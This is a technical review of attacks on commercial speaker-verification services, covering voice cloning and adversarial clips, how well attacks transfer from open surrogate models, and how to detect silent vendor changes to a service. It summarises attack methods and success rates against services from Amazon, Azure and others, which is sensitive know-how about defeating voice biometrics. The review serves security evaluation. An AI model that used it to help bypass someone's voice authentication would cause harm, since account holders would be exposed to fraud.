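Here g stands for everything that happens to the audio before scoring, such as the phone line, resampling and the removal of silence. A success rate measured on an open model carries over to a commercial service only if the two models represent voices similarly, the thresholds are set so that both systems accept the same share of strangers, g has similar effects in both, and the countermeasure stops few extra clips.

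Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers*, measured how much preprocessing can affect results. Their attack clips had succeeded every time on three commercial services. When the team reduced the clips to 8 kHz, the sampling rate of an ordinary phone call, and converted them back, only 18% succeeded. The services also recognised only 75% of genuine recordings after the same treatment. An attacker who expected the conversion could allow for it, but a test on clean 16 kHz files would not reveal its effect.

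The match can be looser if the researcher claims only that an attack is possible, but all four conditions must hold to support a claim that the attack works 80% of the time on a commercial service.

### Clones that passed one open verifier

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* that voice cloning can "easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems", and in the introduction they promise to evaluate commercial platforms. But they tested only one verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN model they trained themselves on VoxCeleb. The January 2026 text names commercial products only in a list of voice-cloning tools. Two of the six authors work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, but the paper describes no test of the bank's own system.

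The team trained three open voice-cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers in AISHELL-3, a public speech dataset. Two of the tools turn text into speech, and the third, RVC, converts one person's voice into another's.

| Cloning tool | Clips accepted | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

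These rates are high given that the team set the threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, which is NIST's limit. Even clones from RVC, the least successful tool, passed more than 4,000 times as often as the threshold was meant to allow for strangers. A verifier can therefore meet NIST's limit for zero-effort impostors and still accept about half of all clones.

Hong and colleagues report neither the threshold nor the false rejection rate, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the threshold. If each tool's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the results for GPT-SoVITS and RVC imply a threshold of about 0.58. On the same assumption, 80% of the Bert-VITS2 clips would pass, close to the measured 82.7%. The team gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for genuine speech, so this threshold would probably admit most real customers, though it would reject some. The ECAPA-TDNN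 model that Ahmed and Imtiaz tested rejected 5.1% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and a stricter threshold can only raise that figure.

The 0.01% rate is uncertain. The team set the threshold for it on "the development set", which could mean ten of the Mandarin speakers or part of VoxCeleb. Ten speakers form only 45 pairs, far too few to establish such a low rate. VoxCeleb has many more speakers, but they mostly speak English, so the same threshold might accept more or fewer strangers who speak Mandarin. It is also unclear whether the bypass rates cover all 50 speakers or only the ten in the test set.

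The experiment doesn't connect these rates to any commercial service, and earlier tests suggest that services differ widely. Jingdong accepted four times as many of Chen and colleagues' clones as Azure did. The result from Hong and colleagues is a good reason to test a bank's verifier with current cloning tools, but it doesn't reliably predict how that verifier will perform.

### Whether results on strong open models generalise

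Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not get permission to test commercial services, but they "expect our findings to generalize to such systems". They argue that commercial services use similar deep-learning architectures and that their attack needs only similarity scores, which some services return. They also chose strong targets, including models released by NVIDIA and by Alibaba's 3D-Speaker research group.

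Commercial services plausibly use similar architectures, but the paper offers little evidence of this. It cites Microsoft's overview of its speaker-recognition interface, but the bibliography's note on that page is about confidence scores. Similar architectures would not guarantee similar results. Two of the target models, SimAMResNet34 and SimAMResNet100, differ mainly in depth and were trained on the same dataset. The single-shot attack's success rate was 14 to 15 percentage points higher on the smaller model, at both the equal-error threshold and the stricter lowest-cost threshold.

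An intermediate version of the iterative attack shows more clearly that results on some models may not carry over to another. At the stricter thresholds it succeeded against 99 to 100% of targets on four open models, but against only 6% on the fifth, NVIDIA's TitaNet-L. The first four were all trained on the same dataset, VoxBlink2, so testing them was closer to repeating one test four times than to running four independent tests. A researcher who had tested only those four would have expected the attack to work almost every time on TitaNet-L too. The final version, which added a second training objective, reached 100% on all five.

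The argument from scores is stronger for the iterative attack than for the single-shot one. In the iterative attack, the attacker only needs to know whether a change to the clip raised the score, so the attack could work with an unfamiliar scale. Amazon rounds its scores to whole numbers, however, which might hide small changes. The single-shot attack treats each score as the cosine of an angle, so an attacker would first have to convert Amazon's scores using a formula that Amazon did not publish. Hwang and colleagues argue that such conversions should work, but they did not measure this. Neither attack works on a service like Jingdong's, which returns only decisions.

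The models from Alibaba and NVIDIA broaden the evidence. The two Alibaba models were trained on speech from about 200,000 speakers, according to their developers. Hwang and colleagues attacked them with a separate version of their method, trained on Chinese speech.

| Target | Single-shot, equal-error threshold | Single-shot, stricter threshold | Iterative, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM++ (Alibaba) | 71.43% | 4.08% | 100%, about 1,400 queries |
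| ERes2Net (Alibaba) | 87.76% | 16.84% | 100%, about 600 queries |
| TitaNet-L (NVIDIA) | 68.46% | 17.03% | 100%, about 800 queries |
| Four models trained on VoxBlink2 | 62–92% | 20–60% | 100%, about 500–1,000 queries |

The three company models have the three lowest single-shot rates at the stricter threshold. If they are the best stand-ins for commercial products, as the team suggests, readers should expect a single-shot rate closer to 4 to 17% than to the 91.65% in the abstract. The 4.08% figure is itself imprecise. The percentages for the Alibaba models are consistent with a test set of 196 recordings, in which case 4.08% would be only eight successes.

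A model that a company releases for research may also differ from the one it sells. The paper gives no evidence that any bank uses these three models, and the team had to choose their thresholds itself. The iterative attack succeeded every time on seven models, which is a serious warning for any service that returns scores against a customer's template, but its success rate on a particular service and how many queries it would need there are unknown.

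### The countermeasure a surrogate leaves out

A researcher could add an open spoofing countermeasure to the surrogate, but the result would depend heavily on the clips she tested. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on speech from their three cloning tools. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new clips from the same tools and 24.84% on 326 recordings that included clips from eight other synthesis systems. A study using this detector could therefore make a login look almost immune to clones or quite exposed to them. Hong and colleagues tested the detector and the verifier separately, so nobody can calculate from the published rates how many clips would pass both.

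Hwang and colleagues ran a smaller check with a different open detector. It flagged 55.9% of clips from YourTTS, the speech synthesiser their attack is built on, but only 12.55% of their own attack clips. It also flagged 8.05% of genuine recordings, so it barely distinguished the attack from real speech. The team warns against concluding from this that detectors are generally weak. A vendor may have trained its detector on similar clips, and the attack is not designed to defeat checks that the caller is a live person.

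### How often attacks transfer between open models

Chen and colleagues used only surrogate models to build the noise-based clips they sent to Azure. An attack "transfers" when a clip built on one model also passes on another. Noise-based attacks are a demanding test of how similar two models are, because the noise exploits details of the surrogate. Voice clones do not depend on a surrogate in this way, so poor transfer of noise-based attacks is not evidence that clones will fail.

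Chen and colleagues built such clips on each of nine open models and tested them on the other eight, with ten enrolled speakers. They report that, before they added their own improvements, transfer to most targets was below 6%, even when the surrogate had the same architecture, training data, acoustic features and scoring method. Of the 72 pairings in their full results, 64 are below 6%, including 29 at exactly zero, and the other eight range from 9.9% to 47.1%.

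A few of the pairings show how little a model's specification predicts:

| Clips built on | Tested on | Same type, training data, features and scoring? | Accepted as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, trained for identification | ResNet18, trained for verification | Yes | 0.3% |
| ResNet18, trained for verification | ResNet18, trained for identification | Yes | 4.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector with cosine scoring | Yes | 4.2% |
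| x-vector with cosine scoring | ECAPA-TDNN | Yes | 43.8% |
| x-vector with statistical scoring | ECAPA-TDNN | Only the type | 47.1% |

The two ResNet18 models are the same network trained for different tasks, yet almost nothing transfers between them. ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector model with cosine scoring also match on all four properties, but transfer is ten times as high in one direction as in the other. The highest transfer rate comes from a surrogate that differs from its target in training data, features and scoring. A researcher could not use these properties to choose a surrogate with any confidence, even if a vendor disclosed all four.

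Chen and colleagues then built each clip on several surrogates at once. For one ResNet34 target, this raised transfer from 2.2%, the best result with any single surrogate, to 34.5%. Randomly distorting the audio during construction helped further, and the full method produced the high rates on Azure. Poor transfer from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe.

### Why an attack on four services did much better

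Ge and colleagues report that their attack, VoxCloak, succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts on services from Google, Unisound, iFlytek and TalentedSoft. They assume that many developers reuse one of a few common "feature extractors", their term for both simple acoustic features and whole embedding models such as x-vector. The attacker needs a recording of the target speaker and about 300 queries to identify which of four candidate extractors best fits the service. After that, they can make any number of clips without further queries.

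These queries explain most of the apparent conflict with the 6%. Chen and colleagues obtained that figure with a surrogate that nobody had checked against the target, while Ge and colleagues chose theirs because the service had accepted clips built on it. Transfer depends heavily on the surrogate, ranging from 0.5% to 47.1% against ECAPA-TDNN in Chen and colleagues' own results. When Ge and colleagues tried an older attack that relied on transfer alone, it succeeded in only 18 of 80 attempts on the same four services. Their clips also contained much fainter noise than Chen and colleagues' clips, so louder noise does not explain the difference.

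The tasks differed too. For three of the four services, the near-100% result appears to come from closed-set identification, in which the service returns the closest enrolled speaker and never rejects anyone, so there is no threshold to clear. On the same three services, VoxCloak succeeded in 52 of 60 verification attempts (86.67%) and 47 of 60 open-set identification attempts (78.33%). Adding Google's service, which the team tested only for verification, brings the verification total to 71 of 80 (89%). That is still high, but the baselines are weak because the team tried only ten strangers on each service.

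VoxCloak also does not prove which extractor a service uses. A clip built for x-vector may pass because the service uses x-vector or another extractor that responds similarly. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, but a researcher who wants to use x-vector as a surrogate in other experiments needs to know how far the similarity extends.

The team tested seven voice assistants without the queries, assuming that all seven used x-vector. They played each clip through a loudspeaker and allowed two tries. On five assistants, 119 of 150 attempts succeeded (79%). On the other two, Samsung's Bixby and OPPO's Breeno, 28 of 60 did (47%). The team attributes the lower rate to an unfamiliar extractor and takes the remaining successes as a sign of partial transfer. But overlaying the attacker's voice on a recording of the real user succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts on the same two assistants, so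 the surrogate may have contributed very little there.

### What to measure on the closed service

A researcher with even limited access to a service can check a surrogate before relying on it. She can send the same recordings to the surrogate and the service, including genuine speech from enrolled speakers, ordinary speech from strangers and finished attack clips. If the service returns scores, she can set the surrogate's threshold so that both systems accept the same share of strangers. She should also send phone-quality copies, because the surrogate is a poor model of the service if reducing the audio to 8 kHz changes the service's results but not the surrogate's.

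Agreement between two models on ordinary speech is not enough to predict whether attack results on one will hold for the other. Hwang and colleagues compared their local model's scores on ordinary recordings with those of the five main targets. SimAMResNet34 was the closest match, with an average difference of 0.069, yet the single-shot attack worked better on two models that matched less closely. Differences of this size also matter near the threshold, since each model's lenient and strict thresholds were only 0.11 to 0.14 apart.

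Similar overall success rates are weak evidence too. Suppose the surrogate and the service each accept 60 of 100 attack clips. If their decisions were unrelated, they would still agree on about 52 clips, 36 that both accept and 16 that both reject. The researcher has to compare the decisions clip by clip, which is possible even with decision access. If the service accepts 55 of the 60 clips that the surrogate accepted and 5 of the 40 that it rejected, the two agree on 90 clips, and the surrogate has some predictive value.

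She can use those results to predict how the service would treat a larger batch of similar clips:

expected rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of new clips that the surrogate accepts. The service's acceptance rate is a for clips that the surrogate accepts and b for clips that it rejects. If the surrogate accepts 80% of the new batch, the invented figures above give:

0.8 × 55/60 + 0.2 × 5/40 = 75.8%

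The prediction holds only for the kind of attack used in the check. In Chen and colleagues' verification tests, Azure and Jingdong accepted similar shares of the noise-based clips but very different shares of the clones, so a surrogate that passed the check on noise-based clips would need a separate check on clones. A researcher who tries several surrogates should also choose among them using one group of speakers and measure agreement using another, because the best surrogate's lead will be partly due to luck.

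A researcher with no access to the service cannot estimate a or b, but she can run the attack on several models with different training data and publish the whole range of results. For Hwang and colleagues' single-shot attack at the stricter thresholds, that range is 4 to 60%.

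## Detecting changes in a service during and after a study

The vendor of a commercial service can replace the model, or any of the parts around it, without telling anyone. The same clip may therefore get a different score next year, whereas a researcher who keeps a copy of an open model can expect the score to stay the same. Commercial speech and language services have changed often enough that anyone who tests a voice service over several months should check for changes. The simplest check is to send the same recordings again and compare the results.

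### What can change

If a service accepts a clip in March and rejects it in June, the cause may be random variation or a change in one of several parts of the service. If the service returns scores, each kind of change would produce a different pattern in the scores for a fixed set of recordings.

| What changes | Likely effect on the same recordings |
|---|---|
| Model | Scores move for most clips, whoever is speaking |
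| Default threshold | Scores stay the same, and only clips between the old and new thresholds get a different decision |
| Audio preprocessing | Scores move mainly for some recordings, such as short, noisy or phone-quality ones |
| Added countermeasure | Synthetic clips start to fail, while nearly all genuine clips still pass |
| Stored template | Scores move only for clips compared with that template |
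| Interface | Field names, error codes or accepted formats change, but scores do not |

These patterns are only clues to what changed. A vendor could train a new verifier to give synthetic speech low scores, and the result would look like an added countermeasure. A tester with only decision access cannot distinguish a higher threshold from a model that gives everyone lower scores.

Tests of language models have the same limitation. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a test that lets customers who buy access to a language model through a reseller check whether they are getting the right one. It sends 250 simple multiple-choice requests and compares the frequency of each answer with that from a trusted source. Some models failed the test when only their settings were changed. The team concludes that the test alone cannot distinguish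 a substituted model from another change in the system.

### Version strings and vendor notices

Requests to Azure's speaker-recognition service specified the version of the interface, not the model. In *Speaker Recognition API returns "Unauthorized"*, a post on Microsoft's support site, the developer Gouri (2025) included a request whose web address ends in "api-version=2021-09-05". A date like this normally fixes the format of requests and responses, so that customers' software keeps working when the vendor changes the system behind the interface. Microsoft could have replaced the model several times under the same date. It evidently expected to upgrade its algorithm, since it kept customers' enrolment audio for that purpose.

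Gouri sent the request in December 2025, more than two months after Microsoft retired the service. The error described the service as "gated", and another user advised Gouri to apply for access. Neither the version date nor the error showed that the service had closed.

A model's name can be just as unreliable. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which sells access to open language models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that they found the entry after their monitoring had detected a change.

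Amazon's notices for Voice ID were mostly about features. AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID is now generally available* (2021) dates the launch to 27 September 2021. Amazon added the spoofing detector on 6 September 2022 and customisable fraud watchlists in March 2023. AWS's overview of the service gives no model version and no information on whether callers had to enrol again after an update. Amazon stored callers' audio as well as their voiceprints, so it could have rebuilt the voiceprints without contacting the callers.

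A tester can ask the vendor in writing whether the model or the stored templates have changed since a given date, but the answer may not help much. When a group that monitored language models asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

### The countermeasure Amazon added

Amazon's addition of a spoofing detector to Voice ID is the clearest known case of a speaker-verification service changing after an attack study. Kassis and Hengartner do not date their tests of Voice ID, but the service had no countermeasure at the time, so they probably ran them before September 2022. They reported their findings to Amazon and write that it "has since deployed a CM" (countermeasure). Their acceptance rates therefore describe the earlier service, and they left the new detector to future work.

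The order of events does not prove that the report caused the change. Other vendors, including Nuance and ID R&D, already advertised spoofing detectors, and Amazon may have been working on one before it heard from the researchers.

A tester who recorded only Voice ID's authentication decisions could have missed the change, because the spoofing score was separate. Repeating the study in 2023 with authentication alone might have produced a similar acceptance rate, even if AWS would have flagged the same clips as high-risk for a customer who had turned on fraud detection.

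### How often other services have changed

Researchers have tracked changes in several related services, but no comparable record exists for speaker verification. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest collection, 1,761,417 outputs gathered from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. (Its first author, Lingjiao Chen, is not the Guangke Chen who led the Azure attack study.) The collection covers six tasks, with three services for each. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

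One task was recognising short spoken commands. The table gives the services' accuracy on two sets of spoken digits, DIGIT with 2,000 recordings and AudioMNIST with 30,000.

| Service | Dataset | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | DIGIT | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| IBM | DIGIT | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Microsoft | DIGIT | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Google | AudioMNIST | 88.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
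| IBM | AudioMNIST | 98.3% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| Microsoft | AudioMNIST | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

IBM's results on AudioMNIST show why a tester should also check for changes during a study. Accuracy fell by seven points in 2021 and had recovered by 2022, so a comparison of the first and last years would have shown almost no change. In an earlier paper, *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) traced part of the drop to the service misrecognizing "four" as "five".

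A stable overall rate can also hide many individual changes. Between 2020 and 2021, IBM's accuracy on DIGIT rose by 3.3 points, a net gain of 66 recordings out of 2,000, but the service gave a different answer for about 412 recordings (20.6%). An attack study could find the same success rate twice even though different people had become vulnerable.

Some of these differences may not come from updates. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a later study that used HAPI, left out one of the four speech datasets. The omitted dataset contained duplicate identifiers for which the same service had given different predictions in the same period. Either different recordings shared an identifier or the service was inconsistent, and either way a comparison between years would overstate the change.

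### When the scores move

A change in the score scale is particularly serious for speaker verification because customers and researchers choose thresholds for a particular scale. On DIGIT, Microsoft's average confidence in answers that stayed the same rose by 31.7 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, while accuracy fell slightly. A customer who trusted only answers with confidence above 90% would have trusted many more answers in 2021, without any gain in accuracy.

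The closest parallel to a voice service is the Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if its score is above 0.5. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a public set of about 99,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had dropped to or below the threshold, and only 232 had risen above it.

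The shift also affected comparisons between studies. The team rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was about six months old. The result on the main measure changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

If two studies attack the same voice service and the later one reuses the earlier one's threshold after the scores have shifted, the attack that looks better may simply have faced a more lenient service. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers date every score and keep a control set to rescore whenever they add a model. If the control set's results change, they should rescore the older models too. These recommendations apply directly to speaker verification.

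### How likely a change is during a study

The best estimate of how often a service changes comes from monitoring language models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services hourly, for over four months in total, and identified 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per service per year.

If changes arrive at random at a rate r per year, the chance of at least one during a study of t years is:

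1 − e^(−rt)

For the 60-day study in the earlier example of query limits, a rate of 0.86 changes a year gives a 13% chance of at least one change during the study. Rates ranged from zero to 2.2 a year across providers, and the highest, for Fireworks, would give a 30% chance. A voice service may change less often, since a new model could make its customers' stored templates unusable. But the risk is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

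### What carries over to voice

Methods for detecting changes in language models compare two sets of outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a service and from a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date. They then test whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set. With 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median chance of detecting an altered model was 77.4%. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models.

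The comparison of earlier and later outputs carries over to voice, but the measure of distance does not, because it counts mismatches between strings of text. Gao and colleagues left other kinds of output to future work. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use a measure that would suit similarity scores better. They send one short prompt repeatedly, average the model's score for each possible next word, and see how far the averages have moved. For a set of m voice clips, the same measure would be:

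S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

Here aᵢ is the average score of clip i before the suspected change and bᵢ is its average afterwards. To decide whether S is unusually large, the tester shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and recalculates S each time. If a voice service always returns exactly the same score for the same clip, this test is unnecessary, because a single different score proves that something has changed.

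With decision access, clips near the threshold are the most useful. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found the equivalent for language models, which is prompts for which two possible first words are almost tied. These prompts are very sensitive because even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method worked about as well as the next-best one that used only the models' outputs, at a thirtieth of the cost. The team then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

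The invented scores in the first section show the same effect for a voice service. Raising the threshold from 90 to 92 changes only one of the 30 decisions, the one for the genuine sample that scored 91. A test set without that sample would not have revealed the change.

Near-ties in one language model were almost no help in finding near-ties in another. Testers should likewise choose near-threshold clips separately for each voice service, and choose new ones after a major change to that service.

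### A protocol for a reference set

A reference set is a fixed set of recordings that the tester sends repeatedly to detect changes in the service. The following protocol would suit a study of a few months.

1. **Choose and freeze the recordings.** Include genuine speech, strangers and synthetic clips, with phone-quality copies of some of them. Many clips should be near the threshold. Save the exact files and a checksum for each, so that a later update to the tester's own audio software cannot pass for a change in the service.
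2. **Measure repeatability.** Before the study, send the whole set at least twice on the same day and again a few days later. Count how many scores and decisions differ.
3. **Repeat the set on a schedule.** Send it just before the first attack clip, at regular intervals during the study and just after the last clip.
4. **Use control profiles.** Leave one enrolled profile untouched throughout. At every run, enrol the same speaker again from the same recordings under a new profile.
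5. **Log everything.** Record the time, region, account, interface version and settings of each request, and keep the complete response, including error codes and any reported threshold.

Finding clips near the threshold is easy when the service returns scores. If it returns only accept or reject decisions, the tester can lower the quality of a genuine recording in small steps and keep the last version that passes and the first that fails. If the service's results vary slightly between runs, some clips will seem close to the threshold only by chance, so the tester should select clips using one run and measure the baseline from later runs.

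The repeatability test matters because identical requests can give different results. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues saw language models' scores fluctuate for two weeks around a stable average, partly because a request's result depends on which other requests the server is processing. Amazon's voice service could return a cached result, so each repeat needs a new session. A service might also treat a file it has received before as a replay and reject it. To check for this, the tester can hold back some clips from the same speakers and send them if old clips start to fail.

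The control profiles help identify which part of the service changed. If clips score differently against both the old and the new profile, the cause is probably the model, the preprocessing or another shared part. If only the old profile's results change, the vendor may have rebuilt the stored template, or the service may have updated it after successful logins. If only the new profile's results differ, enrolment has probably changed. This comparison works only if enrolling twice from the same recordings gave the same results to begin with, so the repeatability test should include repeated enrolment.

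Logging the region is useful because vendors may release an update in one region before another. An interface change can also interrupt the monitoring. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 words or word fragments of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through the marketplace OpenRouter. This blocked the requests for one-word outputs that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues relied on.

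On Jingdong's service, one run of 300 clips uses 60% of the daily query allowance and costs 150 RMB. Ten runs during a 60-day study would use six days' allowance and cost 1,500 RMB, not counting the re-enrolled profiles. Checking a language model is far cheaper, at between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the 250-request test by Miao and colleagues.

### How many clips are enough

Suppose a change affects the decision on 1% of all inputs, and the reference set is a random sample of 300. The chance that at least one clip changes is:

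1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95.1%

A change that affects one input in 1,000 is much harder to catch, and the chance of detecting it is only 26%. Using clips that score near the threshold improves the odds. If the change affects 5% of those clips, 59 of them are enough for a 95% chance of detecting it. Clips of the same speaker tend to change together, so the chance of detection will be lower than these figures suggest if the set has few speakers.

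A single changed decision proves that the service has changed only if the service always gives the same decision for the same input. If 0.5% of decisions differ between two runs by chance, a set of 300 clips will show at least one difference 78% of the time even when the service has not changed. If a repeatability test on 300 clips finds no differences, the rule of three shows only that the rate of chance differences is probably below 1%.

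A set deliberately chosen to include many near-threshold clips is also unrepresentative. If 5% of its decisions change, the attack success rate may have changed by far less. To measure that change, the tester has to resend a random sample of the attack clips.

Chen, Cai and colleagues developed a way to spend a limited number of queries on this second question. Their method divides the data into groups and sends more queries from groups where the service's answers vary most. For accept-or-reject decisions, their formula makes a group's share of the queries proportional to:

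group size × √[2a(1 − a)]

where a is the group's acceptance rate. With equally large groups of genuine clips (99% accepted) and attack clips (50% accepted), 600 queries would divide into about 100 genuine clips and 500 attack clips. In their tests on commercial services, the method needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same accuracy.

### When some decisions change

Suppose that between two runs of the 300 clips, 12 decisions change from accept to reject and two change from reject to accept. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 286 unchanged clips and asks whether a 12–2 split could be luck. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of two or fewer changes to accept would be:

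[C(14,0) + C(14,1) + C(14,2)] / 2¹⁴ = (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.0065

C(14, k) is the number of ways to choose k clips from 14. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way, gives p = 0.013. The service has probably become stricter on these clips.

The test detects only a change in the overall acceptance rate. Seven changes in each direction would give p = 1, although 14 decisions had changed. The tester should also compare the total number of changed decisions with the number expected from the repeatability test. If 1% of decisions normally differ between runs, the expected number is three, and the chance of 14 or more is about three in a million. Both calculations assume that the clips are independent. If all 12 new rejections belong to one speaker, a problem with that speaker's template is the more likely explanation.

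Repeated testing raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 40% with ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level. A simple correction divides the 5% by ten, giving 0.5%, and the p of 0.013 would no longer be significant. The tester can check the result by sending the set again the next day, since a real change should still be there.

After a confirmed change, the study has results from two versions of the service. The tester should report them separately and set aside the results for any clips sent between the last normal run and the first changed one, because nobody can tell which version processed them. If the scores have moved, the old threshold is no longer valid, and the tester has to find a new one that gives the same false acceptance rate.

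Finding no change supports a weaker conclusion than finding one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on three unofficial resellers of language models, warns that passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples it used. A voice service could pass every run even if its results had changed for accents or phone lines missing from the reference set.

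### What nobody can check after a service closes

Once a vendor shuts down a service, outsiders can no longer test it. Researchers may therefore never be able to explain the gap between the two false rejection rates for Azure, 0.72% and about 24%. Microsoft could have changed the service between the two studies. Running the same reference set a few times and recording the dates would have tested that possibility.

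Archived results can still answer some questions, depending on what the researchers saved.

| Question | Answerable after closure? |
|---|---|
| How many finished clips would have passed at another threshold? | Yes, with the scores |
| Did some speakers account for most of the successes? | Yes, with a decision and speaker code for each clip |
| Did the service change during the study? | Partly, with dated runs of a reference set |
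| Does an open model agree with the service on individual clips? | Yes, with the audio and the decisions |
| Would clones from a newer tool have passed? | No |
| Would the attack have got past a countermeasure added later? | No |

The audio is the most useful part of the archive, but it is also the hardest to share because the recordings could help someone clone the volunteers' voices. The volunteers' consent has to cover storage and any publication. A team that cannot release the recordings can still publish the scores, decisions, dates and anonymous speaker codes.

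Even old studies may have unused evidence of this kind. Kassis and Hengartner published the 474 synthetic clips they selected. If they also kept Voice ID's decision on each modified clip, they could still count the successes for each speaker and check the six-attempt rates they calculated.

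## Tests run with the vendor's cooperation

With a vendor's cooperation, testers can measure directly much of what outsiders have to infer. The vendor can keep one version of its model running throughout a test, lift the query limits, disclose the thresholds its customers use and send each clip through the verifier and the countermeasure together. Checking NIST's limit on false acceptances, which would take 60 days under Jingdong's daily cap, might take hours on the vendor's own hardware. Few published tests use all these advantages. NIST's evaluations have huge numbers of trials but mostly test research systems. Commercial laboratories test real products but publish little about the results.

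### NIST's speaker recognition evaluations

NIST's first speaker recognition evaluation, in 1996, had 10 systems and 4,000 trials. Recent rounds typically have hundreds of systems and millions of trials (Greenberg, 2024, *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*). The latest round, SRE24, attracted 11 teams from 26 sites (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*).

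In the audio track, a system receives enrolment speech from one person and scores how likely it is that the same person is speaking in a test recording. NIST used phone calls and videos recorded outside North America in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Some trials compare speech in two languages, or a phone call with a video. Impostors are always the same sex as the target, which makes them harder to reject than speakers chosen at random, but they are ordinary speakers rather than attackers.

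NIST uses the cost formula from Hwang and colleagues' threshold calculation, with two different weights on false acceptances:

cost = false rejection rate + β × false acceptance rate, with β = 99 and β = 199

The thresholds are fixed in advance at ln 99 (about 4.6) and ln 199 (about 5.3). Suppose a system rejects 5% of genuine samples and accepts 0.05% of impostors at the lower threshold, and 6% and 0.02% at the higher one. Its detection costs are 0.0995 and 0.0998, or about 0.10 on average. A system that rejected everyone would have a cost of exactly 1. Because the thresholds are fixed, a system that separates speakers well can still do badly if its scores are on the wrong scale.

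NIST divides the trials into eight groups by sex, by whether the languages match and by whether the sources match, then calculates the cost for each group and averages the results. Women therefore count as much as men even if the data contain fewer of them, but the average can still hide a poor result for one group. The grouping does not separate speakers by accent or age.

Customers cannot use the results to choose a vendor. Participants may publish their own scores, but they may not publicly compare themselves with another named participant without written consent, advertise their standing or claim NIST's endorsement. NIST's summary report omits the participants' names. However, NIST ranked results by team in its 2020 challenge on telephone speech.

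Names would not help much anyway, because the entries are seldom products. Every team must submit a system trained only on a common set of speech data, and it runs the system itself and sends NIST the scores. In a disclaimer on *SRE10 Results*, NIST warns that vendors generally entered research systems in the 2010 round and that the evaluation should not be treated as product testing. *ABC System Description for NIST SRE 2024* describes a joint team of universities and two vendors, Phonexia and Omilia, so the team's score is not a score for either company's product.

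In NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024), developers hand over a complete, self-contained copy of their software, and NIST runs it offline on recordings the developers never see. This keeps the software version constant and stops developers from tuning to the test data. The 2024 pilot was by invitation only, and NIST does not appear to have published any results from it.

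### Laboratory accuracy tests and vendors' own figures

A vendor can also pay a laboratory to measure its product's accuracy under ISO/IEC 19795. The main part of this standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), sets out how to run and report a test, but it does not cover deliberate attempts to defeat the system or set a general pass mark. "Tested to ISO/IEC 19795" therefore describes only the method, and a customer still needs the error rates.

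In one such test, the Australian laboratory BixeLab ran 28,576 comparisons on a product from Kaizen Secure Voiz. The false match rate was 0.87% and the false non-match rate was 5.01%, according to Biometric Update's *KSV voice biometrics accuracy confirmed to ISO/IEC standard by BixeLab*. The article calls this a pass, although 0.87% is 87 times the limit NIST sets for the biometrics that NIST allows. It doesn't give the number of speakers or the number of comparisons between different people. A later promotional piece, Gulf News' *Kaizen Secure Voiz launches its patented voice biometric solution at GITEX Global*, lists the product as "NIST/NVLAP accredited", but that accreditation belongs to the laboratory.

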